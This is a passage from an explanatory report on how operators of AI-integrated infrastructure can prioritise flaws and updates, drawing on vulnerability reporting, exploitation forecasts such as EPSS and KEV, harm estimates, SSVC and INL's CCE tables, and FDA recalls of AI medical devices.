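A language model's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one another time. If a model gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time, a vendor's engineer who repeats the request 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. For the same reason, 20 safe answers after an update are only weak evidence that the repair worked.

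A second difficulty is that the vendor of a hosted model can change it without changing its public name. By the time an engineer reads a report of a problem, the model it describes may no longer exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Developers told the researchers that a useful report has to identify the model, its version, the product through which the person reached it and the person's location. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

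Vendors also decline many reports as a matter of policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which set out what outsiders may report and how. It found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among policies that took a position on each kind of flaw, all nine accepted reports of unauthorised access to data and 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection. Only three of 11 accepted *jailbreaks*, which persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, and one of seven accepted *hallucinations*, confident answers that are false.

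Some of the vendors' reasons are valid. Some vendors said that the behaviour was expected, others that it had no measurable effect on security or that nobody could reproduce it reliably. OpenAI noted in its policy that some problems cannot be fixed directly. A false answer about a film's release date is not a security vulnerability, but the vendor may put it in the same excluded category as a false answer about which breaker is safe to open, which could kill an electrician.

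These policies mostly govern which reports a vendor accepts or pays for. An excluded flaw can still receive a CVE, but this seems less likely because vendors often assign the numbers for their own products. The counts for particular flaws are also small. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of the companies that provide large general models. This may be the more troubling figure for infrastructure, since an operator might use such a platform to build a demand forecast or a fault detector. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers find these platforms harder to reach, which may explain why so many of the vendors lack a channel, but being hard to reach does not protect a platform against safety faults.

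Even when someone reports a flaw, the company that receives the report may not share it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, although several models can have the same weakness. Their reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, produces one machine-readable report that a person can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. Because it accepts safety faults as well as security flaws, it suits a pump controller better than most existing forms do. They have tested it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

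Ordinary flaws can be missing from the CVE list too. On 5 October, Empirical Security, a company that models vulnerability risk, counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that already appeared in public notices but had no record in the list. A scanner that reads only the list would miss all of these flaws, including some with working exploits.

An operator therefore also needs reports from suppliers' notices, its engineers' fault logs and its own tests. The electricity company could give each flaw found this way an internal number and put it in the same queue as the CVEs. A queue filled only by a vulnerability scanner will never include the drifting voltage model.

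### Coverage and efficiency

Once the operator knows which systems are affected, it can ask which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. Security researchers judge a method of picking these flaws by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the method selected. *Efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 open flaws and attackers will exploit 20 of them next month. A rule based on severity selects 500 flaws, including 15 of the 20. Its coverage is 15/20, or 75%, and its efficiency is 15/500, or 3%. Another rule selects 30 flaws, including 12 of the 20, so its coverage is 60% and its efficiency is 40%.

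Coverage is worth comparing only between methods that require the same amount of work. The severity rule's higher coverage helps only an operator that can fix 500 flaws in a month. If the staff can fix only 30, a random pick from the 500 would include about one flaw that attackers use, compared with 12 under the narrower rule.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and many organisations fix everything rated 7 or above. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, that rule selected just over half of all rated vulnerabilities (CVEs). It covered 74.6% of the CVEs with exploitation activity in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of the CVEs it selected had such activity. This low share is unsurprising because CVSS base ratings describe the flaw itself and don't forecast attacks.

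### Known exploitation

Evidence that attackers have already used a flaw is the most direct sign of how likely an attack is. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalog when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and owners have a clear action to take. The evidence comes from government, industry and public reporting. CISA has begun to list flaws in AI tools, including one added in May 2025 in Langflow, a program for assembling AI applications from ready-made blocks.

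The catalog's entry conditions exclude many of the problems that concern an AI operator. Contaminated training data at one waterworks, for example, has no CVE number, so it cannot be listed however much damage it does. The catalog also depends on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. Thousands of companies watch for attacks on popular web software, but a pump-control model used by six utilities may have nobody watching it, so its absence from the catalog is weak evidence that it is safe.

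KEV is a yes-or-no list, as *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out, so it doesn't rank the flaws on it. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which uses the catalog to test other scores, notes as a limitation that the listing date is not the date of the first attack. Attackers may have been exploiting a flaw for weeks before CISA lists it, so a new listing is a reason to check exposed systems for signs of a break-in as well as to patch them.

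### Predicted exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, developed EPSS with academic researchers, and the scores are updated daily. EPSS uses a machine-learning model to find patterns that came before past attacks. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), the model's inputs include the CVE's description, the time since its publication, and threat reports from commercial and public sources.

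The best published figures for EPSS's coverage and efficiency are for version 4, from 2025. Empirical Security found that, at roughly the same coverage, EPSS selected about 6% of CVEs, compared with 51% for the CVSS rule, and its efficiency was 47%, compared with 6%. An operator following EPSS would have had about an eighth of the work of one following the CVSS rule.

EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on a test of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one would score 1. The announcement doesn't report coverage or efficiency, and neither can be calculated from this score alone. Empirical Security builds the model and sells services around it, so an outside test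 would be welcome.

The operator chooses the cut-off, which sets the balance between coverage and efficiency. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* gives figures for an earlier version of EPSS, from research by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST. Fixing everything above 0.6 covered about 60% of exploited flaws at 80% efficiency. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised coverage to about 80% and cut efficiency to 50%. A hospital with spare engineers might choose the lower cut-off, while a small water company might choose the higher one. These percentages can't be compared with those for version 4, which counts more kinds of exploitation.

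*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports a much less favorable result for EPSS. It looked up the earlier scores of 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalog. Fewer than 20% had scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The study concludes that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A cut-off of 0.5 is very strict for a 30-day forecast, because only a few per cent of CVEs see any activity in a month. A flaw with a score of 0.2 would rank near the top of most queues and still count as a miss. The two tests also define exploitation differently. EPSS version 4 was trained on activity against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, roughly ten times the whole KEV catalog in that study, so much of what it predicts never reaches CISA's list. The 22.4% figure is harder to dismiss. Those flaws had no forecast to act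 on, presumably because attackers struck before publication or very soon after.

Operators of AI-integrated systems have further reasons to be cautious about the scores. The forecasting model learns from past attacks, but AI serving software has a short history. The forecast covers the whole world, so an attacker particularly interested in one country's grid hardly affects it. Scores can also change when the model is revised, so an operator with a fixed cut-off may have found its queue longer or shorter on 15 June even though attackers had done nothing new.

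In an older complaint, a member of the EPSS interest group called the process opaque, writing on the website of CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Members could see performance figures but not how the model worked, and nobody guaranteed that the data would stay free. An operator that writes EPSS into its procedures should decide what it will use if the scores become unavailable.

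### Estimating past exploitation

A flaw can have a low score today and still be one that attackers used last year without anyone telling CISA. Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring proposed a measure for this in 2025 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (LEV) combines a flaw's old EPSS scores into an estimate of the chance that somebody has already exploited it. In simplified form, with one score for each 30-day period since publication:

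*LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Each *p* is the EPSS score for one period, so each bracket is the chance of no exploitation in that period. Suppose a flaw in the generator software has scored 5% in each of the past 12 periods. The chance that nobody exploited it in that time is 0.95¹², or 54%, so its LEV is 46%. A team that looked only at today's 5% would probably put the flaw near the bottom of its list.

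The calculation wrongly treats the periods as independent. Attackers who ignored a flaw for eleven months are probably not interested in it, so the true figure for the generator software may be well below 46%. Any error in EPSS also carries into LEV and builds up over time. Mell and Spring asked for industry data to test the measure because nobody had established its margin of error. LEV is most useful for finding old flaws that deserve a second look, but it is too uncertain to justify ranking one of them above a flaw that attackers are known to use.

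### Automatability and exposure

KEV, EPSS and LEV all depend on what attackers have already done somewhere, but two other signals are available before the first attack because they are based on the flaw and the system.

A flaw is *automatable* if an attacker could write a program that carries out every step of an attack without being adapted to each target. One person could then attack every vulnerable system on the internet in an afternoon. Automatability is one of the questions in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that uses answers about a flaw to choose an action. CISA publishes answers to some of the SSVC questions alongside CVE records. Analysts have to judge automatability from a description of the flaw, and their answers can become outdated. A step that needed a skilled person last year may not need one now that AI agents do much of this work, so an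 old "no" is less reliable than an old "yes".

*Exposure* is whether an attacker can reach the system, especially from the public internet. Unlike the other signals, it depends on the operator's own network, so the operator's staff can check it. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 combines such signals with the likely damage from an attack.

The year-long scan of Ollama servers shows how an AI tool becomes exposed. Ollama has no built-in login. Xu and colleagues explain that a normal installation accepts requests only from its own computer, but the official container image accepts them from the network, and many tutorials tell users to change the normal setting so that coworkers can connect. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then use the models and even delete them.

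The number of exposed servers rose from 10,473 on the first day of the scan, in February 2025, to 16,059 on the last day, a year later. These daily counts are a better guide to the scale of exposure than the total number of addresses seen over the year, because half of those addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Only 6,619 were visible on at least 180 days. Some may be decoys that security researchers run to watch attackers, which would inflate the count.

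For each of the five vulnerabilities that Xu and colleagues tracked, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after tracking began with a version older than the fix. One release from 2024 was the most common version over the whole year. People were evidently installing software with flaws that its developers had already fixed, perhaps from an old package or a saved copy. An operator can make the same mistake when it rebuilds a server from last year's backup, so it has to keep scanning for flaws it has already closed in its inventory.

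The version number alone does not prove that anyone could attack a given server, because the settings matter too. The results also don't carry over to vLLM or other serving programs with different default settings. Most of these servers surely belong to hobbyists and small companies. A utility can check whether it has exposed servers by scanning its own public addresses from outside, which takes a few hours and often turns up something nobody remembers installing.

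An attacker can reach a language model through the text it reads, even without network access to its server. The example bank's model may run deep inside the bank's network, where no outsider can connect to it, and still read emails from strangers every day. For prompt injection, the inventory needs to record where the model's inputs come from as well as which networks can reach the machine.

### When attacks begin before the signals arrive

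Each signal's usefulness depends on when it arrives. VulnCheck's median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation is 80 days, but attackers exploit some flaws much sooner, including some in AI tools. In March 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig recorded attacks on a new Langflow flaw about 20 hours after its publication. In April, it recorded attacks on a flaw in Marimo, a program in which data scientists write and run code, under ten hours after publication.

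Working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw can also appear quickly. Tenable's *Cyber Risk Lurks in the Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* covers 63,862 CVEs from January 2024 to September 2025. Only 2.6% had a public demonstration, but 56% of those demonstrations appeared in less than a week. Vulnerabilities took 15 days on average to reach the US national database, which many scanners use, so an operator that waits for its scanner may learn of a flaw after a demonstration is public.

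KEV is later still by design, because it lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. Suppose the electricity company checks the catalog every Monday, then needs two days to test a patch and a day to install it. If attackers start exploiting a flaw in the chatbot on Tuesday and CISA lists it on Friday, the chatbot is open to attack for nine days, six before the company sees the listing and three while it tests and installs the patch. Daily checks would save three of the nine days, but they wouldn't shorten the three days before the listing or the three days of testing and installation.

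This delay does more harm as attackers automate more of their work. When each attack needs a skilled person, the first victims are few and the catalog's warning reaches other operators in time. If a program attacks every reachable system on the first day, most of the damage is done before the warning arrives.

A company can sensibly use exposure and automatability to decide when to start work, and KEV and EPSS to decide when to speed it up. Suppose 600 notices arrive in a month, and the inventory matches 40 of them to installed systems. Six of the 40 affect systems that can be reached from the internet, and attackers could automate the attack for three of those six. The company can start on those three on the day of publication, even without evidence of exploitation. It can hold the 34 flaws in unreachable systems for a normal maintenance window while watching for a KEV listing or a rising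 EPSS score. This rule is an illustration, and its weak point is the 560 unmatched notices, because any notice about a system missing from the inventory would be among them.

A low score does not make an exposed system safe. A KEV listing is good evidence of danger, but the lack of one in the first days after a vulnerability is published is almost no evidence either way. A low EPSS score is also weak evidence in those days, because exploit code, public discussion and attack reports have had little time to accumulate.

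The electricity company's chatbot ranks first on both exposure and known exploitation. The generator software can wait if its machine really has no connection, which someone should confirm first. These signals don't help with the voltage model, because no attacker is involved, so the company has to estimate the likelihood of unsafe settings from its own records. If the model's proposed settings went outside the safe range on three of the last 60 days, the rate is 5% a day, and the chance of at least one such day in the next 30 is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Very few CVEs ever receive an EPSS score that high, and the real chance is probably higher because the drift is getting worse.

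## Judging how much harm a failure would do

To decide how soon to retrain its voltage model, the electricity company has to consider both the 79% chance of an unsafe setting and the harm that setting would do. The retraining can wait if the setting would only add a little wear to a transformer, but it should start now if the setting would burn out the transformer and leave a town without power for two days. The company can't judge this harm from a CVE record, because the same software may run a chatbot in one company and a pump in another.

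### Eight criteria and how to measure them

Most of the criteria below come from ordinary safety and security practice. The model's authority, the time to intervene and the ability to work without the model matter particularly for AI, and CISA and its partners discuss all three. The last column gives invented answers for the voltage model.

| Criterion | Question | Voltage model |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | How many people could a failure injure or kill? | None directly; some at risk in a long outage |
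| People served | How many people would lose the service? | 8,000 homes |
| Length of outage | How long until the service returns? | Two days |
| Damage to equipment | What would break, and how long would a replacement take? | One transformer; several months |
| Spread to other services | Who depends on this service, and how long can they cope without it? | A pumping station with eight hours of stored water |
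| Authority over equipment | What can the model do before a person approves it? | Change voltage settings |
| Time to intervene | How long do staff have between a wrong output and the harm? | 40 minutes |
| Working without the model | Can staff run the service without it tonight, and for how long? | Yes, on older automation |

The number of people served should include those at every site that one flaw could affect. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a guide from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL), gives the example of a utility that buys one type of controller for all its sites to keep them consistent. If an attacker disables all of the controllers, the utility may not have enough people to replace them. A water company that runs the same pump model at 40 stations has a similar problem, even without an attacker.

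For damaged equipment, replacement time often matters more than price. Losing a cheap part that takes six months to deliver can do more harm than losing an expensive one the company has in stock.

The time available to intervene is useful only when compared with the time staff need. Suppose a wrong setting would damage a transformer after 40 minutes. If an alarm sounds after 10 minutes and an engineer needs 15 more to correct the setting, the company has 15 minutes to spare. At night, when the engineer on call lives 45 minutes away, the damage would occur before the engineer arrived. Staff should therefore rate the system on the shift with the slowest response.

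Freeman and colleagues point out that utilities have automated some functions, such as keeping generation in balance with demand, because people can't perform them quickly enough. For such functions, an operator should answer "yes" to the last question only if other automation can take over from the model.

### The same flaw in an adviser and in a controller

Suppose the generator-maintenance model and the voltage model run on the same serving software, and a flaw in that software lets an attacker alter their outputs. The flaw has the same CVE and severity score for both systems. The generator model makes perhaps a dozen recommendations a month, and a person schedules each repair, so an engineer has days to notice a healthy part on the list. The voltage model changes a setting every minute, or 43,200 times in 30 days, and nobody reviews the changes before they take effect. If attackers are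 equally likely to reach both systems, the company should patch the voltage model first.

A system's place in the network gives a rough idea of its authority. Engineers often describe industrial networks with the *Purdue model*, which runs from level 0, the sensors and motors, to levels 4 and 5, the office systems. CISA and its partners list uses of AI at each level. They describe the risks separately, so the last column below only illustrates how those risks might appear.

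| Level | Use of AI | Possible effect of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and motors | Supplies data for training models | Bad readings spoil every model that learns from them |
| 1: local controllers | Small models balance loads or hold equipment in a safe state | Equipment moves before anyone notices |
| 2: control of one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff | Staff miss a real fault, or stop the process for a false alarm |
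| 3: control of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and advise staff | Staff repair the wrong machine, or the right one too late |
| 4 and 5: office systems | Language models and agents help with business processes | Staff plan from false information |

An office agent with a permanent connection into the control network has more reach than its level suggests. CISA and its partners want operators to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, and an operator that finds one doing so has a more serious problem than a late update.

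Formal methods are also starting to include autonomy. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft, sorts AI agents into copilots, specialists and prime movers. For the same flaw, it often recommends faster action when the agent is more autonomous.

### SSVC's scales for safety and mission

SSVC, the method that turns answers about a vulnerability into an action, includes two scales of consequence that an operator can also use alone. CERT/CC's *Human Impact* defines both. The safety scale adapts the international safety standard IEC 61508 and has four levels:

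- *Negligible*: minor injuries at worst, or a problem that staff can easily handle.
- *Marginal*: major injuries, or a problem that takes the staff's full attention and effort.
- *Critical*: a death, broken parts in a system that can still recover, or a problem beyond the staff's abilities.
- *Catastrophic*: several deaths, or the total loss of the physical system.

According to CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, one type of harm is enough to set the level, so a fault that breaks a transformer is critical even if nobody is near it. The page also advises staff to find out which backups exist before choosing a level. For example, manual operation may limit the harm at a sewage plant, while in banking the insurance that prevents bankruptcies matters more.

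The mission scale concerns an organisation's *essential functions*, the work it must keep going. At the lowest level, only less important work suffers. At the next, an attacker cripples the activities that support the essential functions, which continue for a time. Above that, one essential function fails for longer than is acceptable, and at the top more than one fails, or all of them do. CERT/CC combines the scales as follows:

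| Safety | Other work degraded | Support crippled | One essential function fails | Mission fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Low | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Marginal | Low | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Critical | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Catastrophic | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The voltage fault is critical for safety because it could break a transformer. If it also cuts off the town for longer than the company can accept, an essential function fails and the combined rating is high. The generator model and the chatbot both get a low rating if their failures injure nobody and disrupt only less important work.

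CERT/CC's written definitions don't match this table. In four of the 16 combinations, the definition gives a rating one step higher. For instance, major injuries together with the failure of one essential function are "high" in the definition and "medium" in the table. The definitions also leave out the combination of a critical safety level with the failure of one essential function. An operator should choose one version and write it down. Where the two differ, the higher rating is the safer choice.

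### Working back from unacceptable events

Rating flaws one at a time is slow when hundreds of notices arrive each month. In INL's method, *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering* (CCE), a team instead begins with events that the organisation could not accept, then works back to the systems that could cause them.

Freeman and colleagues tell the team to assume that an attacker already has full access, expert knowledge of the plant and ample resources. This takes likelihood out of the discussion, so nobody can dismiss an event by arguing that no attacker would get in. The team sets a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair, and lists events that would cross it. It takes ideas from past accidents, engineering failures and natural disasters, then drops any event that an attacker couldn't cause through a computer.

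The team scores the remaining events on area affected, duration, breadth of the attack, confidence in the restored system, safety and cost. Each criterion earns 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, which the team multiplies by a weight from 1 to 3. Freeman and colleagues work through an accident at a new power plant. An interruption in the power supply shut down the control system, the oil pumps for a steam turbine failed to start, and the turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. With the criteria in the order above, the score is:

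*3×1 + 3×5 + 3×3 + 2×3 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 38*

The maximum is 70, so the event scores 54%.

In later phases, the team maps the systems behind the worst events and works out what an attacker would need to know. It then looks for engineering changes that would make the physical damage impossible. The map is probably the most useful result for ranking updates. If the electricity company lists the loss of a large transformer as an unacceptable event, it might find that the voltage model, the protective relays and the engineers' remote-access software could each cause it. When a notice reports a flaw in any of these, the company already knows the worst outcome and can rate the flaw in minutes.

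The total score is a poorer guide because it can be low even when someone dies. An event that killed one worker and had no other effect would score 2 × 5 = 10 points, or 14%, about a quarter of the turbine's score. Giving safety the top weight of 3 would raise this only to 20%. A company can avoid the problem by putting every event with a credible risk of death in the top group, whatever its total.

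CCE also takes a lot of work. *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021) argues that it is most useful to organisations new to securing industrial systems and to those that benefit from its documented rigour. The article proposes a two-step alternative that starts with the same list of high-consequence events. A small water company could make such a list in an afternoon.

INL designed CCE against sabotage, so the method has no step for estimating how often a model goes wrong by itself.

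### Rating faults that have no attacker

For drift, missed alarms and biased outputs, where KEV and EPSS are no help, staff can instead estimate how many harmful events a fault causes:

*harmful events per week = N × e × (1 − d) × h*

*N* is the number of times a week the model performs the task, and *e* is the share it gets wrong. *d* is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *h* is the share of uncaught errors that lead to harm of the chosen severity.

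The illustrative hospital's model moves brain scans with a suspected bleed to the front of the queue. Suppose 40 scans a week show a bleed and the model misses 5% of them, so two patients a week go to the back. In 75% of these cases, a nurse or doctor notices the symptoms and asks for an earlier reading. One in five of the remaining patients suffers lasting harm from the delay. That gives 40 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1 harmful events a week, or one every ten weeks.

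The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and the miss rate rises to 15%. This raises the number of harmful events to 0.3 a week. If retraining takes eight weeks, the hospital should expect 2.4 patients to suffer lasting harm in the meantime, compared with 0.8 under the old miss rate.

The hospital also needs to estimate the harm from working without the model. If radiologists read the scans in order of arrival, all 40 patients wait a moderate time. Suppose staff again spot 75% of them early, leaving ten a week who are not, and that lasting harm occurs in one in 50 of those missed. That makes 0.2 events a week, which is worse than with the healthy model but better than with the faulty one, so the hospital should switch the model off today. Retraining then prevents 0.1 events a week rather than 0.2, so the update is still worth doing but is less urgent.

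The same formula allows comparisons between systems. The illustrative pump model chooses a setting every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. If 1% of the settings are wrong, automatic limits stop 99% of those, and one in ten of the rest bursts a water main, the company should expect 0.02 bursts a week, or about one a year. The scan model causes harm more often, and the harm is worse, so it comes first. If the pump model caused harm more often, someone would have to decide how many burst mains are as bad as one brain injury. The formula can't answer that, but it does estimate how often to expect each.

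*d* is probably the easiest term to overestimate, because managers tend to assume that staff will catch mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews the evidence from health care. In one randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations shown on the images gave no significant protection. In 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, so clinicians kept out only about 42%.

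A later trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm that the investigators linked to the tool. This suggests that *h* was low in those clinics, though a trial of that size could miss rare injuries. An operator that counted only wrong outputs would have rated this system far more dangerous than the trial suggests.

False alarms can lower *d* over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them. They also cite a model in US veterans' hospitals whose false positives increased over the years. If drift makes the hospital's model flag too many healthy scans and staff pay less attention as a result, *d* might fall from 75% to 50%. Harmful events would then double, even though the model misses no more bleeds than before.

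Average error rates also hide bias. A model with a 5% error rate could be wrong for 14% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 4% of everyone else. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a health-planning algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated illness among Black patients. The operator should calculate *e* separately for each group or district and rank the fault by the worst-affected one.

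Errors may also come in clusters. A demand model trained on mild summers could work for months and then fail every hour of a heatwave, when the grid has the least power to spare. For such a model, an estimate for the worst plausible week is more useful than a weekly average.

### Why the risk priority number misorders hazards

Many engineering teams already rate safety faults using *failure mode and effects analysis*. They list the ways a system can fail, rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* (RPN). These inputs resemble those of the formula above, but they are ranks rather than measured quantities.

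The ratings are *ordinal*, so they give an order without fixed distances between the ranks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor rating patients' improvement on a five-point scale. A patient at 4 has improved more than a patient at 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Multiplying three such ratings gives a number with no clear meaning, which can rank two hazards in the wrong order.

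Suppose a team rates two faults 3 for difficulty of detection. One would cause $100 million of damage about once a century, and the team rates it 9 for severity and 2 for frequency. The other causes $10,000 of damage every month, and the team rates it 4 for severity and 5 for frequency. The RPNs are 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 and 4 × 5 × 3 = 60, so the monthly fault ranks first, even though the rare fault does more damage on average, at $1 million a year compared with $120,000.

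Very different faults can also get the same RPN. Severity 8 with ratings of 3 and 3 gives 72, and so does severity 2 with ratings of 6 and 6. Only 120 different RPNs are possible between 1 and 1,000, as *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) notes, and none lies between 901 and 999. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers radiotherapy, uses this kind of analysis but says the number isn't reliable for setting priorities. It says the distortion is worst when severity is high and frequency is low, or the reverse. Many of the failures that worry infrastructure operators most fit that description.

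*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) also questions the detection rating, asking whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. Detection makes a hazard less severe only if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. A radiologist who finds a brain bleed the morning after a model missed it has detected the error, but the patient may already have brain damage.

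INL's impact score has a milder form of the same weakness because it adds weighted ordinal ratings. Teams that have only ratings can still sort faults by severity first, then by frequency and detection within each severity level. This avoids the arithmetic and ensures that a frequent nuisance never ranks above a possible death.

### Medical device recalls as a working precedent

Medicine has a long-running public system for ranking faulty products, and it now covers many AI-integrated systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a recall doesn't always take a device out of use. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, it can also mean repairing or adjusting the device where it stands, so a software update can be a recall. The agency sorts recalls into three classes:

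- *Class I*: a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death.
- *Class II*: a temporary or reversible health problem, or a slight chance of a serious one.
- *Class III*: no health problem or injury is likely.

The classes combine likelihood and severity in words rather than by multiplying scores. The device's manufacturer usually starts the recall, but it doesn't choose the class. A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*. The committee must consider whether injuries have already occurred, how likely and how serious further harm is, and which people are at greatest risk.

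*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

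About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance for sale. Lee and colleagues estimate that this is roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people. The share may be high partly because many AI devices are too new to have had late recalls, but the researchers' survival estimates, which allow for this, also show an early peak. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with about 1.5% a year over the next two. Operators in other sectors might reasonably watch a new model most closely in its first year.

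Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall. Their data end three months earlier, and they matched devices to recalls differently, which probably explains the lower count. Recalls were much more common among devices with reported problems in how people used them (12 of 31) than among the others (31 of 872). After adjustment for other factors, the estimated effect was about threefold, with a plausible range from no effect to more than tenfold.

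The two studies also differ on whether evidence from patients predicts recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their raw figures, where 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. In their adjusted analysis, however, the effect of missing study information was small and could have been due to chance. An operator could treat poor validation as a reason to test a model sooner, but the evidence is too mixed to prioritize its updates on that basis alone.

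*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers attributed 42% of 162 recalls to software design and were still investigating another 23%. Hospitals therefore often have to decide what to do about a faulty device before anyone knows what is wrong with it. All three studies are also quickly becoming outdated. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and about a third are too new to appear in any of the studies.

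Infrastructure operators could use the recall classes almost unchanged for safety faults in pumps or voltage control. They would also need their own criteria, because a recall class describes the product, not where it is used. A Class II fault in one of a hospital's six scanners is an inconvenience, but the same fault in a rural hospital's only scanner may stop emergency care.

### Harm that falls on the public

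Operators may underrate failures that mainly harm other people. Suppose a fault cuts power to 20,000 homes for 12 hours. If each home would have used one kilowatt-hour per hour, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company loses $36,000 in sales. If each household would have paid $3 an hour to keep its power, the public loses $720,000, or 20 times as much. A company that counts only its own losses would rank this fault below a billing error that costs it $50,000.

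Published methods only partly correct for this. INL's cost criterion covers the organisation's own direct losses and leaves out legal claims. Its safety criterion excludes problems that develop during an extended outage, which might include deaths in unheated homes. However, area and duration each have the top weight in INL's example, so a long, wide outage still scores highly. CERT/CC includes harm to other parties in its safety scale, but its combined table rates a flaw that could kill one person while barely disturbing the organisation's work as only "medium", and one that stops the whole mission as "very high" even if it injures nobody. This difference in ratings matters less for a power company, whose mission is to supply the public, than for a company whose main product is less essential.

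There is weak evidence that commercial pressure plays a part. In the study by Lee and colleagues, companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the AI-enabled devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest investors may push these companies to launch early. Listed companies may also sell more units and receive more complaints, which would produce the same pattern even if they were just as careful as other companies.

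Operators can reduce the bias by recording harm in people and hours before converting anything to money. In the example above, the fault causes 240,000 home-hours of lost electricity, and the billing error causes none. Operators can also list the people at greatest risk, as the FDA's committee does, such as patients who depend on breathing machines at home. A rule giving the highest rating to any credible risk of death to the public would correct the "medium" in CERT/CC's table.

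Someone other than the system's owner should also check the rating. A committee of FDA scientists does this for medical devices, but a small utility has no such committee and may know its own plant better than any outsider. It could instead ask the organisations that depend on it how a failure would affect them. They have a reason to exaggerate, since a higher rating would bring their supplier's updates forward, so an electricity company, for example, should ask the local hospital how many hours of fuel its generators hold rather than how important its power supply is.

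## Decision tables that turn criteria into deadlines

The electricity company now has estimates of how likely an attack on each system is and how much harm a failure would do, but it still has to turn them into update deadlines. A *decision table* does this without arithmetic. It lists every combination of answers to a few questions and gives an action for each, so engineers only have to find the right row.

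### How SSVC reaches an action

CERT/CC's researchers designed SSVC as an alternative to ranking vulnerabilities by a severity score. A company that writes software faces different decisions from one that runs it, so SSVC has a separate table for each. The table for organisations that run software has four questions, each with a fixed set of answers:

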